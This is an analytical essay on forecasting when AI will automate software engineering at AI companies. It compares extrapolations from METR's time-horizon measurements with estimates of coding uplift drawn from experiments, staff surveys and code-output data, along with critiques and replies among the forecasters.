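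A 125-year threshold is longer than any task software engineers do, and few of their tasks take even a year. The thresholds are this high because METR's tasks are easier for AI than real work of the same length. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if it were measured on a company's real work and timed against the best engineers. He raised this to ten years to allow for METR's tasks and its way of timing people.

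There are now rough estimates of how much easier METR's tasks are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap of that size by adding about five doublings, or 20 months in the example above, but Naam found that the gap was growing, in which case no fixed correction would work. But Naam estimated the METR-based horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap could come from that conversion.

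Other evidence from real work supports this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI staff do in their jobs. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Designing tests is closer to research than to coding, so this failure is more relevant to forecasting the superhuman AI researcher than the automated coder. But engineers use judgement too, and a longer METR horizon may not show that an AI has it.

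On some other work, AI does better than its METR horizon implies. Cotra, who now works at METR, pointed to AI agents that had written a C compiler or moved a large game to a new platform. These tasks would take a person weeks or months, but the instructions can be extremely precise. She judged that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such work, when the longest measured horizon was 12 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had earlier compared other fields, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

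Cotra also doubts that very long tasks are a separate kind of challenge. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces, write down how they fit together and work on them in parallel. If all long projects were like that, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could handle a project of any size, so the threshold would be 80 hours and the worked example would give February 2028. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

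With so little to go on, forecasters fall back on their impressions of current models. Kokotajlo, for example, lowered his threshold from three years to one after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. The change is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he would have expected from its horizon, because real work would then require a shorter horizon than he had thought. But the new figure wasn't based on a measurement, and another forecaster could have been equally impressed and chosen two years. In the same AI Futures Project update, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because of METR's new set of tasks. With a three-year threshold and steady growth, that cut brings the date forward by 18 months, compared with six for the change of threshold.

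### AI 2027's two methods

The forecast behind *AI 2027* was an early attempt to use METR's trend to predict when the superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic built two models for it in April 2025.

The simpler model, called time horizon extension, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes at the time, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. The model then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and adjusted for companies having better AI internally than they had released.

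With Lifland's ten-year threshold, the horizon had to double 16.3 times. At a steady pace, this would take 73 months, until April 2031. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 37 months, until April 2028. The model's median was earlier, in 2027, largely because the model included an increasing speedup of AI research from AI itself.

The other model, benchmarks-and-gaps, began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of realistic machine-learning engineering tasks. People and AIs get continuous scores on it instead of passing or failing. Lifland and Jurkovic treated a score of 1.5 as saturation. They thought the best human on each task would score about that on average. The best AI at the time scored roughly 0.6. They fitted a logistic curve to past high scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

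An AI at that level would still be some way from a superhuman coder, because RE-Bench tasks are short, give clear feedback and involve little existing code. The forecasters therefore listed what was missing and estimated how many months of progress each gap represented, at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
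| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave separate estimates. Their medians for the gaps add up to about 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. The simulation drew a size for each gap, added these, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

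Estimating each gap separately shows the assumptions that the time horizon method combines into a single threshold. Someone who thinks AI will struggle without ready-made feedback can raise the estimate for that gap. But the forecasters had good data only for the time horizon and cost gaps, and estimated the others much less rigorously. The largest gap in Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates was based on METR's trend, which the time horizon method also uses, so the two methods were not independent.

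### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models, after going through their code as well as their documentation. The main target was the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*t* × (1 − *d*ⁿ) / (1 − *d*)

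When *d* is below 1, the total time never exceeds *t*/(1 − *d*). With a first doubling of 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. AI therefore passes any threshold by then, whether it is a month or a trillion years. titotal thought such a strange curve needed strong support, and criticized the model for shortening each doubling by exactly 10% in every superexponential run instead of allowing for uncertainty.

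The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the starting horizon and the doubling time should be changed together. On this view, doublings get easier because the AI has become more capable, so an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon should have a much longer doubling time than one with a 15-minute horizon. Shortening only the horizon moves the AI to an earlier stage but keeps the later stage's pace.

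That answers the nanosecond example. It doesn't help with the threshold, because on this curve even an enormous threshold adds little time once the doublings are short. Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement over whether the threshold is ten years or six weeks therefore changes the forecast by less than eight months. The forecast depends almost entirely on *t* and *d*, which are hard to estimate.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. The fit was poor, and the cause turned out to be a bug. The model needed to estimate how much AI would speed up research at each point between the present, when research was going about 1.1 times as fast as without AI, and the superhuman coder, when Lifland expected it to go 8.5 times as fast. Halfway there, the figure should have been 1.87. The code gave 3.06, because it interpolated the whole multiplier instead of only the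 part above 1. Fixing this moved the median about nine months later and made the fit to the past much better, although the forecasters admitted that they had been lucky with the superexponential version, which they had not checked before publication.

The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. All the corrections together, including a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median in the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

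The forecasters accepted that they had combined the parts of benchmarks-and-gaps badly, and that many different curves fit METR's data. They rejected titotal's advice not to base decisions on a model that has neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good record of prediction. Lifland argued that people have to make decisions, such as whether to start law school, that depend on some view of AI timelines, even an unwritten one. He considers an explicit model combined with intuition better than intuition alone. titotal worried that precise dates would make people overconfident. A correction of more than two years within months of publication partly supports that worry, though the original 80% interval for this model, 2025 to 2039, easily contained the corrected median.

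### Do the doublings get easier?

The AI Futures Model keeps the same curve but lets *d*, which it calls the doubling difficulty growth factor, vary between simulations, with a median of 0.92. The factor applies to effective compute instead of time. If the next doubling of the horizon takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, the one after that takes a 10^*d*-fold increase. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth, a factor below 1 gives superexponential growth, and a factor above 1 gives growth that gradually slows.

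To see how much the factor matters, take the worked example again and assume that effective compute grows steadily, so that *d* applies to months as well:

| Threshold | *d* = 0.92 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | July 2028 | September 2029 | January 2032 |
| 3 work-years | October 2028 | March 2030 | July 2033 |
| 125 work-years | May 2029 | January 2032 | September 2040 |

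The effect is greater in the full model. METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing this one factor could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date, which comes from a factor of 1, is 17 years later than the matching date in the table. The model had a slower doubling time at the time, about 5.5 months, but that accounts for only two of those years. Most of the rest presumably comes from slower growth in computing power and staff after 2030, which holds back progress for longer when many doublings are left.

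The main argument for a factor below 1 is that some future AI should have an infinite horizon. If an AI can do every task human experts can do, however long, at least 80% of the time, its 80% horizon is infinite. METR made this point when it introduced the measure. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the doublings must eventually get easier.

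An AI might instead fail more and more often as tasks get extremely long. Lifland thinks this is less likely, because an AI on a long task also gets more time and computing power. He imagines human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal, so they could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for a task. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, and the coders could tell when they had succeeded, they would complete the task 87% of the time.

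Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when the doublings start to get easier. Growth could stay exponential until the automated coder, which only has to replace a company's engineers, and become superexponential afterwards. The AI Futures Project considers this possible but expects the effect to appear earlier.

The reason it gives is that an AI mainly needs more specialised knowledge to go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, while long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another. Lifland estimated this effect from his own coding experience, without first checking what his numbers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a factor of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave 0.7. These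 estimates imply that the factor isn't constant, but he kept a constant factor because he found no better curve that was as simple.

titotal found this unconvincing for AI that learns from huge numbers of examples. There are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, titotal suggested, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. That would make long tasks harder for AI to learn, not easier.

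Doubling times have fallen from about seven months to about four or less, which is consistent with superexponential growth but could also reflect a single change to a faster exponential or a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed the faster pace to companies spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and its successful attempts get reinforced. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. November's update showed no sign of the slowdown yet. Its 3.6-month doubling time amounts to tenfold growth a year, the same pace as in the post.

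Some of the earlier acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have made progress look faster in those years. This effect can't explain the following year's growth from one hour to 12, a doubling every 3.3 months, because Fithian found that difficulty rose nearly steadily in that range.

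Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability exists on which every extra point is the same amount of improvement, which is what a claim of exponential improvement requires. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. It expects the time horizon to curve upward but not the Epoch Capabilities Index, because only the horizon compares AI with people who themselves find long tasks difficult. A forecaster can use the curve only with a threshold on the same scale, and there is less evidence for the threshold than for the curve.

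New data will only slowly show whether the trend is superexponential. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that a superexponential curve published with *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes that August. The best model's was still only about 1.2 hours in February 2026. This counts against one steep curve, but milder ones are much harder to rule out. Suppose the doubling time is four months in February 2026. If each doubling then takes 0.92 times as long as the one before, the horizon in November is only 9% longer than if the doubling time stays constant. After two years it is about 3.6 times as long. The interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12, so METR would need much more precise measurements to distinguish the two trends before the earliest dates in the table.

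Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the factor, and left it out of the simpler model. Kwa would rather estimate how much AI already speeds up engineers, which is closer to what the forecast is about and needs no assumption about tasks that take centuries.

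## Coding uplift as an anchor

Forecasters who anchor on uplift have far fewer doublings to extrapolate than those who use time horizon. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the automated coder would arrive at a speedup of 20x, between four and five doublings away. Time-horizon thresholds of one to 125 work-years were 11 to 18 doublings away in February. Because fewer doublings remain, a forecast based on uplift depends much less on whether each one gets easier.

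The weak point of this anchor is its data, because the uplift trend in use since August comes mostly from staff surveys and informed guesses. A reply under the AI Futures Project's Q1 2026 update had called uplift studies the most notable alternative to METR's trend, if someone could get a solid trend from them.

### Why forecasters subtract one

Forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one, the speed that AI adds, because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. Suppose uplift is 2x today. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, uplift was 1.5x five months ago, 1.25x ten months ago, and closer still to 1x before that. If uplift itself doubled every five months, the history would be less sensible, because uplift would have been 1x five months ago and 0.5x ten months ago, meaning that AI was halving engineers' speed.

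Kwa's simplified model for METR provides a theoretical reason too. In that model AI does a share *f* of the work and humans concentrate on the rest, so

uplift = 1 / (1 − *f*)

uplift − 1 = *f* / (1 − *f*)

The second expression is the odds that AI can do a randomly chosen piece of work. Because *f* follows a logistic curve in the model, these odds grow exponentially as the logarithm of effective compute rises. Uplift minus one therefore doubles at regular intervals as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate.

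Subtracting one from uplift changes the forecast as well as the past growth rate. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is 1.7 doublings. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings. Uplift would reach 20x in about ten months if it kept doubling at the same rate, but in about five if uplift minus one did.

### Kokotajlo's forecast

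The simplest uplift forecast puts uplift minus one into the usual formula for counting doublings. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x:

months left = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Doublings | Months | Date |
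|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Threshold 40x | 5.3 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Doubling time 2.5 months | 4.2 | 11 | July 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

Halving or doubling the threshold moves the date by about five months, and doubling the doubling time delays it by 21 months. The present uplift can matter just as much, because subtracting 1 from small uplifts that look similar can leave very different values. An uplift of 1.2x adds five times as much speed as one of 1.04x, and that difference moves the date by nearly a year.

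If each doubling took 0.92 times as long as the one before, the automated coder would arrive less than three months earlier, while a three-year time horizon would be reached 17 months earlier.

The threshold is as high as 20x, even though the AI only has to match what engineers do by hand, because the AI Futures Model assumes that AI takes over the easiest tasks first and keeps getting faster at them. By the time it can match the company's staff on the hardest task, it is far ahead on all the others, and the engineers have been free to concentrate on the few tasks left. In the full model, the median uplift at that point is 32x. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x to allow for companies using AI inefficiently.

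### Calibrating the full model

The full model calculates the uplift at the milestone instead of taking it as an input. With the uplift anchor, forecasters enter the present uplift, the doubling time of uplift minus one, and the shape of the distribution of task difficulty. One shape the AI Futures Project gives as an example has a long tail of hard tasks that remain after AI can do most of the others. These inputs determine a single capability level for the automated coder, which the model calculates.

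A stripped-down version makes this concrete. Let the share of tasks that AI can do follow the S-shaped curve with its 105% ceiling, use Kwa's formula for uplift, and let effective compute grow steadily. Starting from Kokotajlo's 2x and five months, the doubling time changes as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Uplift | Doubling time of uplift − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 5x | 4.4 months |
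| 90% | 10x | 3.7 months |
| 95% | 20x | 2.8 months |
| 98% | 50x | 1.6 months |

The doubling time gets shorter because of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, uplift minus one would double at a constant rate. With a ceiling of 105%, the share left to humans reaches zero, and it halves faster and faster on the way. Cutting it from 20% to 10% takes 4.8 months, and cutting it from 10% to 5% takes 3.5 months. The effect is small far from the milestone, so a plain exponential is a good approximation there.

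In this version, uplift reaches 20x after 18 months instead of 21, and AI can do every task after 23 months. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier would rise from 161 points to about 190 in those 23 months. A forecaster would then treat 190 as the level an automated coder requires.

That level depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With a ceiling of 101%, full automation takes 34 months, and with 110% it takes 20. Uplift is 2x today and growing at the same rate in all three cases, so measuring current uplift or its growth rate more accurately wouldn't help a forecaster choose between them. The full model adds up labour differently, so its figures would differ, but it has the same problem because it also infers how hard the last tasks are from how quickly AI is taking over the easier ones.

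The full model also lets the growth of effective compute vary. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post quoted the website's uplift-anchored result for Kokotajlo's inputs as a median of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. The median is seven months earlier than the simple formula's May 2028, presumably because doublings get faster near the milestone and AI speeds up research on the way there.

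### What people mean by uplift

Published uplift figures range from less than 1x to more than 10x, partly because they measure different things. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four meanings of uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A serial speedup of 4x means that AI helps a company as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A parallel speedup of 4x is equivalent to having four times as many similar employees, which is worth much less because people get in each other's way. Uplift can also mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or the share of the work that AI does.

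In the AI Futures Model, the serial speedup is roughly the square root of the parallel speedup. Having four times as many engineers therefore gives a serial speedup of only about 2x, and a forecaster who used 4x instead in Kokotajlo's formula would get a date eight months too early.

The difference between serial and parallel uplift also affects the growth curve. Kwa's argument for an exponential applies to parallel uplift. The August post describes uplift as a speedup, which sounds serial. If Kokotajlo's 2x and 20x are serial but it is parallel uplift that grows exponentially, the serial doubling time gets longer as uplift rises, and the wait is about 26 months instead of 21.

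Uplift estimates can also confuse speed with value. A researcher might spend an hour with AI building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. But the researcher wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI, so it adds little to the value of the week's work. When people estimate how long their current work would have taken without AI, they include many such tasks, so the speedup they report is higher than the gain to the company.

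### Experiments with developers

The most rigorous evidence comes from two randomised experiments on experienced open-source developers. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

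METR (2026) started the second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, and both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

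METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

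The experiment can miss most of the gain if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI cuts the time for the submitted tasks by 4%, while the tasks held back make up a third of developers' work and go ten times as fast with AI. The experiment would then show an uplift of 1.04x when the true uplift is about 1.5x. METR thinks that the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers are the heaviest users of AI and so the most like engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

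The slowdown in the first experiment is a problem for extrapolating uplift minus one. Developers who take 19% longer have an uplift of about 0.84x, and subtracting one gives a negative number, which can't reach 19 (an uplift of 20x) by doubling. An exponential can describe uplift only from the time AI begins to help. If that was in 2025, forecasters have little more than a year of data.

### Staff surveys at Anthropic

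Kokotajlo starts his estimate of the doubling time from surveys in which Anthropic asked its staff how much more productive AI made them. The median uplift for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 1.25x among heavy users of Claude Code. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the geometric mean was 4x. If these figures are taken at face value, uplift minus one was doubling every two months.

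Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of earlier models. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted its jump in capability score into 2.86 doublings of the 50% time horizon, from 12 hours to 87, in the two months after Opus 4.6. To avoid extrapolating from this jump, the AI Futures Project used the date on which Anthropic would have reached the same capability on its long-term trend. This lengthened the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate of the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought progress was slower.

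Opus 4.6 was released between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, and the median estimate in its survey was 2x, almost exactly what the uncorrected curve's two-month doubling time implies. But only 16 people answered, with estimates ranging from 1.3x to 8x, according to a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The surveys for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview also had different respondents and averaged the answers differently, so some of the rise between them may be unrelated to AI.

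METR reviewed how Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as negative. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Redwood Research's Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the 4x for Mythos Preview meant. He guessed the serial speedup was about 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering. If he believed the serial speedup was 4x, his median for the automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. He thinks well-informed people at Anthropic would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

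A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested why employees might sincerely overestimate the uplift. Someone who has just got a new model thinks of the tasks that used to fill the day and now take minutes, but hasn't yet noticed which tasks have become the new bottleneck. Bottlenecks also limit whole companies, so most employees can be four times as fast while the organisation speeds up much less. Greenblatt agreed with the argument but doubted that it explained most of the gap.

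### A survey of 349 technical workers

METR (2026) then ran its own survey, from February to April 2026, which measured speed and value separately. The 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. They reported a median speedup of 3x, but a median gain in the value of their work of between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording. When asked the same question about each year, they estimated a gain in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

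These answers may still be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly developers misjudged themselves in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical of technical workers. Few of the respondents do the same job as an engineer at a leading AI company.

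### Inferring uplift from code

Forecasters can measure what engineers produce instead of relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done.

Coding is only part of research, so the gain must be less than eightfold. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas gives

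*U* = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code and *U* is the increase in research output. With half the time on coding, *U* is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

This formula assumes a fixed degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula in which a parameter *σ* sets that degree. A low *σ* means extra code is of little use without more of the other work, and a high *σ* means code can largely replace it.

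| *σ* | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The research uplift barely changes with how well code can replace other work. If extra code is of little use by itself, researchers shift the time they save to the rest of their research, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much in their remaining coding hours. If code can replace other work, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller hourly speedup is enough to produce the same increase. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by a factor of about *e*², or 7.4, and Anthropic's eightfold increase happens to be close to that.

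This is less useful as an anchor than it looks, because the AI Futures Project needs the coding speedup, and the same eightfold increase is compatible with a speedup anywhere from 4.2x to 23.3x. The top of that range exceeds Kokotajlo's 20x threshold. Kwa recommends using code output to estimate research uplift because that estimate is much less sensitive to *σ*, but a forecaster who did that would need a new threshold, since 20x refers to coding.

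The calculation also treats every line of code as equally valuable. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first developer experiment, people wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83, a rough central value, leaves 4.4 times as much code and a research uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. Some AI-written code also hardly matters, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, which nobody at METR would have written by hand.

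Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, found 2x plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on a single number. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Under Kwa's formula, that would be a research uplift of only 1.6x. Anthropic's internal data could probably settle much of this disagreement, for example by showing how much of the new code anyone uses.

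Two other studies had language models judge how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied this method to a month of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. It probably overstates uplift, because it leaves out everything they did without AI and its estimates are for an ordinary experienced engineer, who would be slower than a specialist. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work judged to need more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI considers its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

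### How fast is uplift growing?

The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration affects the estimated doubling time less than the estimated level of uplift. If employees always report twice the true gain, the reported gain (uplift minus one) still doubles at the same time as the true gain. The estimates that cover more than one date give this some support. In one, Amodei said in February 2026 that coding models made the work as a whole perhaps 15% to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months before.

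| Estimate | What it measures | Change | Doubling time of uplift − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic surveys, September 2025 to April 2026 | Staff productivity | 1.25x to 4x | 2 months |
| Amodei, August 2025 to February 2026 | Total speedup | 1.05x to 1.15–1.2x | 3 to 4 months |
| Kwa's formula applied to Anthropic's code, late 2025 to spring 2026 | Research output | 1.6x to 2.8x | 3 to 4 months |
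| Greenblatt, November 2025 to April 2026 | Serial speedup of all work | 1.3x to 1.55x | 5 months |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | Value of own work | 1.3x to 2x | 7 months |

The gains at the end of these periods range from 0.15 to 3, a factor of 20, while the doubling times differ by less than a factor of four. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, doubling times of two to seven months put the automated coder between spring 2027 and early 2029.

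But the range is wider than the table shows. Greenblatt's later figure is for Mythos Preview, so it needs the same correction as the Anthropic surveys. Stretching the period by five or six months raises his doubling time from five months to about 11, which would move the date to 2030. The people in METR's survey expected growth to slow sharply. They expected a rise from 2x to 2.5x in a year, which implies a doubling time of more than 20 months.

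The early figures are also a problem because they are so close to one that a small error changes the doubling time a lot. If the true gain in METR's survey was 1.1x in March 2025 instead of 1.3x, and 2x a year later, the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6. People who exaggerated AI's help in 2025 have therefore made growth since then look slower than it was. Exaggeration cancels out only if it is proportional to the true gain, and nobody has checked whether it is. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months and a longer one of eight are both reasonable guesses from this evidence.

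### Kwa's model and the exchange with Lifland

Kwa's simplified model for METR, published in February 2026, was an early attempt to forecast from automation and uplift without using time horizon. The model starts with AI doing a quarter to a half of the work, which translates to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. At 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, its range for the speed of automation implies that uplift minus one doubles every five to 14 months.

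Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end of that range. With a doubling time of nine months, near the middle, Kwa's model would reach 20x in late 2029. It would reach 99% automation, an uplift of 100x, in about 2031, and slower growth in compute would delay that further. A slower doubling time and a more demanding milestone therefore account for most of the gap between Kwa's median of 2032 for 99% automation and Kokotajlo's 2028 for the automated coder. Kwa also made deliberately conservative choices, such as assuming that AI never quite automates everything.

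Even so, in the model's simulations, software typically becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold. Kwa concluded that AI could become extremely powerful on this slower schedule without ever fully automating coding.

Kwa expected uplift to give much tighter forecasts than time horizon, but Lifland doubted it. Kwa replied by proposing a check against the past. If AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025, and uplift a year later was 1.6x (meaning AI did 37.5%), then the ratio of AI's share to the human share rose from 0.25 to 0.6 in a year. If the ratio kept growing at that rate, AI would do 95% of the work after about four more years of similar progress, when its time horizon would be around 14 years. Kwa thought this should put the automated coder before about 2045, even if time-horizon doublings never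 got easier. That would make the later dates allowed by the time-horizon method, such as 2049, look unlikely.

Lifland asked where the 1.6x came from. Kwa had taken it from the AI Futures Project's own website, where the figure was out of date and should have been 1.8x. With 1.8x, the same calculation gives less than three years instead of four. Raising an unmeasured number by 0.2 shortened the forecast by almost a third, which tends to support Lifland's doubts. He accepted that uplift might give forecasts as precise as those from time horizon, or slightly more precise, but thought there was too little evidence about uplift's current level or the shape of its trend to expect much more.

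They agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026. Kwa also conceded that the simplified model's forecasts were more confident than its author's, and said the remaining doubt was whether later automation will be as easy as early automation has been. By August, Lifland and his co-forecasters were giving uplift more weight than either of the other anchors, mainly because they thought its threshold was clearer and its growth closer to exponential. They still considered time horizon easier to measure.

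### Can a speedup show that AI works alone?

Uplift trends come from engineers working with AI, whereas the firing test is about what AI can do without them. A reader raised this in a comment on the AI Futures Project's August post. The reply was that the transition is continuous, with AI taking on more and more of the coding until it can do all of it, so uplift shows how far along the transition is.

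Kwa's formula partly supports that reply. If humans still have to do a tenth of the work, uplift cannot exceed 10x, however fast AI does the rest. An uplift of 20x means at most 5% of the original work still needs a human. A tool that only helped people type faster could not produce that uplift, so a large enough speedup shows that AI is doing most of the work itself.

It doesn't show that AI can do the last 5%, which may include deciding what to build and noticing when the AI has gone wrong. If AI could never do that part, uplift would level off at 20x and the automated coder would never arrive, but this would be very hard to see in advance. At an uplift of 2x, the doubling time would be only about 6% longer than if AI were on course to approach 100%. The difference would be 27% at 5x and 90% at 10x. Present estimates of the doubling time disagree by far more than 6%, so the data cannot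 show whether AI is on course to become an automated coder or only a very good assistant.

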